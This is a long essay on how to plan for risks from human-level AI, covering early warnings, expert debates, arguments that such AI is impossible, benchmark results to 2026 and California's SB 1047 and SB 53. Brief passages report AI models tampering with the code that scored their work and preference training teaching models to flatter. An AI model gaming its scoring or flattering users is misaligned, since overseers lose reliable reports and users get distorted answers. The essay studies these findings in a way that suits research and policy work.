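In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in The Independent about the risks of AI, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that the world was doing more or less that with AI.

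The comparison assumes that such AI will arrive, which many experts doubted. A message from aliens would make their arrival close to certain and give an approximate date. For AI, the four scientists argued only that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than human brains do. Nordmann would call this physical possibility, which does not show that people can build such a machine. Their argument was stronger than Drexler's about grey goo, because the brain already does most of what human-level AI would have to do. But there is no example of superintelligence in nature.

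The comparison works better as an argument about preparation. People who received the message would surely prepare even though they knew nothing about the aliens' bodies, tools or intentions. They might study the message, look for more messages and try to agree on who should reply.

The four scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks, but they did not ask for restrictions. They were not neutral, since Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of the institutes they named (University of Cambridge, 2014).

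The best-known reply to such worries came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He compared working to prevent evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the world was more like a group already planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe there.

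Their disagreement is mainly about lead time. A population on Mars would grow over generations, and officials could count it as it grew. Even if overpopulation were certain, people could wait to deal with it, because q would be close to zero. Settlers without air, however, would die on the first day. Ng's comparison fits AI if control problems first appear in weak systems that engineers can correct, while Russell's fits if the first serious failure occurs in a system already too capable to stop.

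### The White House and the Asilomar Principles

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that concern about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund long-term research.

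If this is right, a planner does not need to estimate p. The government would be spending the money anyway, so C, the extra cost of preparing for superintelligence, is close to zero. But the reasoning covers only precautions that are also useful against present dangers. An official worried about privacy in 2016 had no reason to study whether a machine might resist being switched off. The committee allowed for some study of such questions by supporting long-term research. It also wanted companies to keep the government informed about progress towards general AI, which would make a late warning less likely.

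In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One of them, on capability caution, is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts do not agree on them. This rules out planning on the assumption that human-level AI is impossible, but it does not recommend any particular precaution.

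Under the Risks Principle, risks from AI systems, especially catastrophic ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" (Conn, 2017). For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn asked six researchers and philosophers what they thought of the principle. Selman called it very reasonable. He was quite certain that the risk was not zero and thought that some AI researchers, though not all, should take it seriously. His view is consistent with the 2009 report, because an unlikely outcome can still be worth studying.

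The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that huge losses would distort the calculation. His example was a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. With 7.5 billion people at risk, the expected loss is 75 lives, which would justify some spending but not a huge programme. If planners also count a quadrillion people who would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to ten million lives. The principle does not specify whom to count, so two people could both follow it and spend very different amounts.

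Nate Soares of MIRI objected that effort should be proportional to how much good it does, and that planners may do better to work on a smaller risk. Suppose one danger has an expected loss of 10, and a year's work would reduce it by 1 percent, saving 0.1. Another has an expected loss of 2, and the same work would halve it, saving 1. The Risks Principle as written favours working on the first danger, but Soares would choose the second. He is right, and the rules in the opening section also depend on how much of a loss preparation averts.

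The computer scientist Dan Weld supported research on AGI but feared that it would distract people from narrower systems. He pointed out that an automated trading system at Knight Capital, much less intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo, had lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He wanted more work on machines that can explain what they have learned, because doctors would need explanations from a medical system long before anyone built an AGI.

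### Preparing for a machine of unknown form

Soares's objection raises the harder question of whether early work on AI safety could do any good at all. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to make future air travel safer might have worked on stronger balloons. Nobody in 1970 or 2009 knew what human-level AI would look like, so safety researchers at those times also risked working on the wrong technology.

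AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), from the research group that Grace helped to start, lists six marks of efforts that seem especially hard:

1. *Novelty.* The problem is unlike earlier ones.
2. *Low scientific concern.* Respected scientists are not very worried.
3. *Complex prediction.* The forecast depends on more than simple physical trends.
4. *Narrow solution.* The work is useful only if the predicted problem arrives.
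5. *Little feedback.* People get one attempt and cannot learn from results along the way.
6. *Long lead.* They begin at least 15 years before they expect the event.

Some people had suggested that AI safety work has all six marks and that very few successful efforts do. AI Impacts pointed out that such successes could be rare either because these efforts usually fail or because people rarely try them. In its own search, it found four fairly good examples: Szilard's secret patent, his later secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt, and H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. All four concern nuclear weapons, so the sample is too narrow for estimating how often early action works.

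Wells's novel shows that a warning can be useful even if it describes the technology wrongly. Wells imagined small bombs that never stopped burning and left battlefields uninhabitable. Real atomic bombs work differently, but the story still helped persuade Szilard to keep his patent secret. However, a technical defence designed for the bombs in the novel would have been useless against real ones.

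Safety researchers also made wrong guesses about AI, as late as 2017. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann (2017) summarised an August 2017 Foresight Institute workshop whose participants included people from OpenAI, Google Brain and MIRI. They thought AGI might well arrive as a "seed", a simple program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Such a program might be bad at language at first, so Duettmann wrote that progress in language processing was not a good indicator of progress towards AGI.

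Two months earlier, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind later language models. Tom Brown, a workshop participant, was first author on OpenAI's 2020 paper about the language model GPT-3. Good had guessed better in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

The workshop's more general advice was sounder. Participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years, and Duettmann recommended safety work that would be useful across many timelines and, where possible, many risks. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the chance of human-level AI is 0.1 and it could take four equally likely forms. A precaution designed for one form costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 if that form arrives, so its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 = 1.25, slightly more than its cost. A general precaution that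 averts a loss of only 20, whatever form arrives, has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 20 = 2. With ten equally likely forms, the narrow precaution's expected benefit falls to 0.5, less than its cost, while the general one's remains 2.

### What carried over to language models

Language models allow a partial test of this, because they turned out to be the most capable general AI systems. The clearest success was a method for training AI from human preferences. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Tom Brown, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to define in code. They showed people about 900 pairs of short video clips and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict the answers, and the robot then practised movements that the program scored highly.

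The researchers saw this partly as safety work, because a machine with a badly written goal might do something its designers never wanted. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year.

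The method has since proved less reliable as a safety measure than as a way to make models useful. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so the method can teach a model to flatter. Stephen Casper and more than 30 co-authors argued the same year that some of its problems cannot be solved within the method, partly because people cannot reliably judge work that is too difficult for them.

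Some early descriptions of AI safety problems also applied to later systems that were unlike the original examples. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so learns to close its eyes. In 2025 the testing organisation METR reported a similar problem in language models, several of which had tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task.

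MIRI's technical research is the clearest case of work that language-model developers have made little use of. Its 2014 agenda dealt with idealised agents. One question was how a machine that acts only on what it can prove could trust a successor that reasons in the same way, given that a sufficiently powerful, consistent mathematical system cannot prove its own consistency. Language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems. In 2020 Soares wrote that a separate line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and in 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. Its early mathematics might still become useful if a later kind of AI is more like those idealised agents.

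People still disagree about how to judge the early concern with human values. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that some early writers had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a good account of what people value, and that language models had solved this problem, since GPT-4 could already judge everyday situations about as well as most people. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values, and had doubted only whether it would act on them. Yudkowsky saw this as the main problem, and thought language models had not helped to solve it.

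These cases fit AI Impacts' marks, a narrow solution and little feedback, fairly well. MIRI's work had both marks, whereas preference learning had neither, because it was useful even if human-level AI never arrived and researchers could test it on existing systems. But the successful work was not very early, since the backflip experiment came only five years before ChatGPT. Work done 15 or more years before ChatGPT contributed some of the questions, including Good's question about a machine's motivation, but hardly any of the methods.

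Preference learning, the most successful precaution, may also have brought human-level AI closer. It made language models easier to use and sell, and critics say this attracted money and sped up the field. Christiano argued in 2023 that the effect was modest, because companies would soon have found similar methods without him. If the critics are right, a planner has to count that acceleration as a drawback of the research, even though the researchers meant it as preparation.

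## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

If human-level AI were impossible, nobody would need to prepare for it. Some scholars say they have shown that it is impossible, or at least out of reach in practice. Planners have to decide how much to trust these arguments, and how much trust would be enough to stop planning.

### How much trust is enough

Hansson's point that expert estimates can be wrong applies to proofs of impossibility too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for such errors by adding up two cases:

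P(event) = P(event given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event given it is unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a planner is 90 percent confident in a proof that human-level AI is impossible, and would give AI an even chance if the proof failed. The planner should then put the chance of human-level AI at 5 percent rather than zero, because (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.05.

In the earlier example, where preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, someone who must prepare now or never should prepare if p is above 2 percent. This planner should still prepare, and would need more than 96 percent trust in the proof to stop. If waiting is possible and the chance of late warning is 30 percent, the threshold rises to about 6.4 percent, and about 87 percent trust is enough to justify waiting. So a planner can justify waiting without being nearly certain that the proof is correct. The result also depends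 on how likely the planner would think AI was if the proof failed. With the same trust in the proof, someone who would then give AI only one chance in ten gets a p of 1 percent, which is below both thresholds.

The formula makes the most difference when the probability is very small. Ord and his co-authors imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is reasonable for a scientific paper. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all checked as carefully as the leading ones do, and journals do not retract every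 flawed paper.

Physicists have made calculations like this about their own experiments. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival, which proves little because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and still found the risk tiny.

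In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, which German physicists had also worried about. Their report, LA-602, concluded that heated air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of two institutes that study such risks, thinks this was probably the first research on whether a new technology could end humanity (Tallinn 2015, in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*). The physicists wanted further work because the argument was complex and they had little experimental evidence. Their conclusion has held in every nuclear test since.

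The other calculation was for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

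Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew that a mistake could kill people, but their model of the bomb was too narrow. A proof that human-level AI is impossible can fail in the same way if it is mathematically correct but describes something other than the AI that people are trying to build.

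Some critics object that the formula would also justify absurd precautions, because nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar complaint, that worrying about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The 5 percent in the example isn't tiny either, though a much stronger proof that human-level AI is impossible would make it so. Physicists have such good evidence for the conservation of energy that nobody needs to plan for perpetual-motion machines.

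### The mind as a complex system

The most sweeping case against human-level AI comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it is impossible for mathematical reasons, and the second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it in eight steps, which come down to five:

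1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations.

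*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) is the newest statement of the fourth step. It depends on the idea of an ergodic process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Its example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Across many players, the average gain is 5 percent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next goes from 100 to 150 to 90, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing, even though the average across players keeps growing.

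Engineers usually train a machine learning model until it makes few errors on a sample of data, and expect it to do well on new data from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the source keeps changing and low error on old data does not guarantee low error in new situations.

A machine that learns from the past has no guarantee of coping with a future that differs from it, but it may still cope. People learn in the same way, and they often manage. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They think no machine can have it because nobody can write down a model of the brain. But brains evolved without anybody modelling them, so intelligence in general does not require such a model. Landgrebe and Smith need a separate argument that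 machines require one.

A popular reply to these arguments is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulator would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it has little bearing on companies that train neural networks on text and then test what the networks can do.

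A better objection comes from William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, who notes that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only known kinds of mathematics and would have to show that no other kind could work. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He thought such a revolution very unlikely, which is a weaker claim than that it is impossible.

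Rapaport also denies the second step. Emulating a brain means doing what it does in the same way, while AI researchers mostly want the same results by any method. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which Landgrebe and Smith think need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare the best that machines can achieve to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. But forecasts are useful, and a partial emulation of the mind might be able to do most intellectual work.

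An earlier version of the argument was easier to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI would have to master human dialogue and that no mathematical model could do so. They said that nothing close to it had been achieved. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a character, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith had already rejected Turing's version of this test, and they meant dialogue "in its full generality", so the result doesn't refute them, but it suggests that they underestimated what existing mathematics could do.

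### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation, which makes human-level AI possible in principle. But they argue that nobody can find the right program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She only has to find a program, within some size limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Even her method doesn't have to succeed every time. The proof that she will fail has four steps:

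1. Take a different problem, which computer scientists call Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time once the strings are long.
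3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program got 600 out of 1,000 right, a perfect program must exist. If it kept getting about 500, there is probably none.
4. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So she has no such method.

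Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproven conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. The conjecture is roughly that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers are easy to check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They add that people who find an AI very human-like have not tested it critically enough. That claim makes the conclusion hard to test, because any apparent success can be attributed to weak testing.

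The most direct reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. He found the problem in the third step. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, including patterns as hard to discover as a good code is to break. A method that learned from human behaviour might fail on these strings, in which case it could not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate. This is much more than she needs, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

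Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to label them well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Learning methods also differ in which patterns they find easily. The network that did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to photographs. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for the possibility that some learning method is suited to it. He doesn't claim such a method exists, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

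His objection seems to defeat the published proof as a claim about AI, though the theorem may well be true of the problem it defines. In the terms of Ord and his co-authors, this is a failure of the model. The theorem also differs from what planners worry about because Dr Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas a machine could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do while behaving quite unlike them.

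If a planner had 90 percent trust in each of two independent proofs, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 percent, and the chance of human-level AI in the example would fall from 5 percent with one proof to 0.5 percent with two. The two arguments here differ, since van Rooij and colleagues grant Dr Ingenia a stable source of data that Landgrebe and Smith say cannot exist. But both assume that human-level AI has to reproduce human thinking or behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments fail, so a planner can't simply multiply their chances of failure.

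### Whether language models are the wrong route

People sometimes confuse these arguments with a narrower claim by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine should instead learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds such systems, so he evidently considers human-level AI feasible.

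One of his arguments, from 2023, is that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one word or piece of a word at a time. If each piece has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, the chance that an answer of 500 pieces stays correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful because models can correct their mistakes. Language models have since completed programming tasks that require far more than 500 pieces of text.

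He could still be right for other reasons. If so, planners should expect a different kind of AI, perhaps later, and some work on the safety of language models would be wasted. Planners would still have no reason to set p to zero.

### What machines could do by autumn 2026

Landgrebe and Smith give reasons to distrust test scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code to prevent memorising, leading models scored about 23 percent at its release, while comparable models scored more than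 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also harder.

They also acknowledge that bad tests do not show that AGI is impossible. But they predict that tests using constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with what they have not seen before.

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. It is a set of small game-like worlds from the ARC Prize Foundation, an American nonprofit. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the worlds. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026 and revised in April, reported a best score of 0.5 percent for a leading model. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the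 games. The model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is evidence against the prediction, because the foundation does not publish the worlds it uses for scoring. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the worlds all belong to one family and developers can practise on similar games. The gap between the two September scores also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

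When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. Even so, few people in 2025 expected AI to solve the whole set so soon. Unlike most intellectual work, the problems have definite answers that a computer can check.

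METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

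METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours, so nobody can tell from this series how much further models have come. A 50% chance of success is also too low for most jobs. The tasks are well defined and can usually be scored automatically, whereas much of an employee's work is finding out what somebody wants.

None of these results proves that human-level AI is feasible, but they can change how much a planner trusts an argument against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner is 90 percent confident that an impossibility proof is sound. The planner thinks a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3 had a 10 percent chance of happening if the proof is sound and a 50 percent chance if it is unsound. After seeing the rise, the planner's confidence in the proof falls to (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 64 percent. With an even chance of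 AI if the proof fails, p rises from 5 percent to about 18 percent. Someone who thinks the proof is compatible with any score on any game would not change their mind, but they also couldn't cite low scores as support for the proof.

### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, published the views of its expert panel in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, are from July 2026.

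| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| FRI: experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI: superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
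| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. FRI defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On Metaculus, a system is weakly general if it passes a short list of tests, including an old video game. The second Metaculus question has harder criteria, which include assembling a model car.

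The researchers' median dates in the first two rows are 69 years apart. The definitions don't explain this gap, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. The wording of the question evidently has a large effect on the answer. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in AI Impacts' survey of the previous year. Judging by recent benchmark results, FRI thinks its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

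These forecasts are therefore poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, but somewhat better evidence about how seriously experts take the possibility that it cannot be built. FRI's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The other 20 percent covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that the panel cannot agree about, and AGI that nobody can ever build, so the median expert gives impossibility at most a 20 percent chance. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the experts share a mistake, and that a panel of physicists in 1933 would have agreed with Rutherford about atomic energy. But giving up planning would be justified only if the experts were wrong about AI by a very wide margin.

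## Rules for AI abilities nobody has yet seen, 2024 to 2026

People who disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive can still agree that developers should check their next model for dangerous abilities. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, that would have required such checks for very large models, none of which was publicly known to exist. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), legislative staff wrote that the bill concerned catastrophic harms from models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". OMB later used the same words about a quantum computer that could break encryption. But California's legislators had to guess what a larger AI model might do, whereas Shor had already worked out what that quantum computer could do.

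### What SB 1047 required

In *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the California Legislature used the amount of computation needed to train a model as a proxy for its abilities. The final text mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly committee estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times the amount used for any existing model, and considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the harms described in the bill. The committee also accepted that models above the threshold might prove harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous, so a state agency was to revise the threshold every year from 2027.

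The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

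Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to promptly shut down every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety protocol that included its tests and its conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and testing. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

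SB 1047 therefore mostly required planning, with a restriction that would apply only if needed. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of the bill as requiring developers to have a safety policy, say what it is and follow it.

An earlier draft exempted developers from most of the duties if they gave reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could not know this without training the model. Turner and Hartzell had noticed the same difficulty with the precautionary principle, under which people must choose remedies for dangers they don't yet understand. The committee removed the exemption, so every covered model would need a risk assessment once it existed.

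The bill handled fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) less successfully. The original developer stayed responsible for altered copies unless somebody used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to alter them. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of copies altered that much. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The final bill kept the limit and added a minimum cost of $10 million.

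### The case for the bill and the veto

Supporters argued that a warning would come too late. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which thought that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late, because AI develops faster than governments make policy and models spread quickly. The second reason is stronger, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download, just as Joliot couldn't recall his published measurements of fission. The committee also thought the duties would add little burden, since they applied only to very expensive models and largely matched what developers said they already did.

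The Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses and would make developers liable for harm they had failed to foresee. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, expected the bill to entrench the largest companies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

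Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

1. Small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security.
2. The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions.
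3. Regulation should follow from empirical evidence about AI systems and where their abilities are heading.

The first reason supports covering more models rather than none. The second makes sense for software that approves loans or steers cars, but a person could get help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot outside any high-risk setting.

The third is more serious, because in 2024 there was little public evidence that models could contribute much to such harms. But before a larger model was built, the only available evidence was extrapolation from smaller ones, and the bill's tests would have produced better evidence as soon as the larger model was ready. Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, so he accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle but rejected this remedy. Wiener answered that companies building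 extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers (Michigan Public, 2024).

### From preventing harm to publishing plans

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose something better. Fortune (2024) noted that one of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had an AI company of her own and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. The researchers took no position on any bill, but they counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

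Physicists have a good theory of nuclear weapons, although the designers of Castle Bravo still underestimated its yield by a factor of about 2.5. Nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. That may be why Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on ways of producing evidence. They recommended that developers publish more about their models, outsiders be free to test them, employees who report dangers be protected, and the state collect reports of things going wrong. They acknowledged that experts disagree about whether AGI can be built, but none of these measures depends on the answer.

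Wiener turned the advice into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million |
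| Harm | Mass casualties, or for some harms $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
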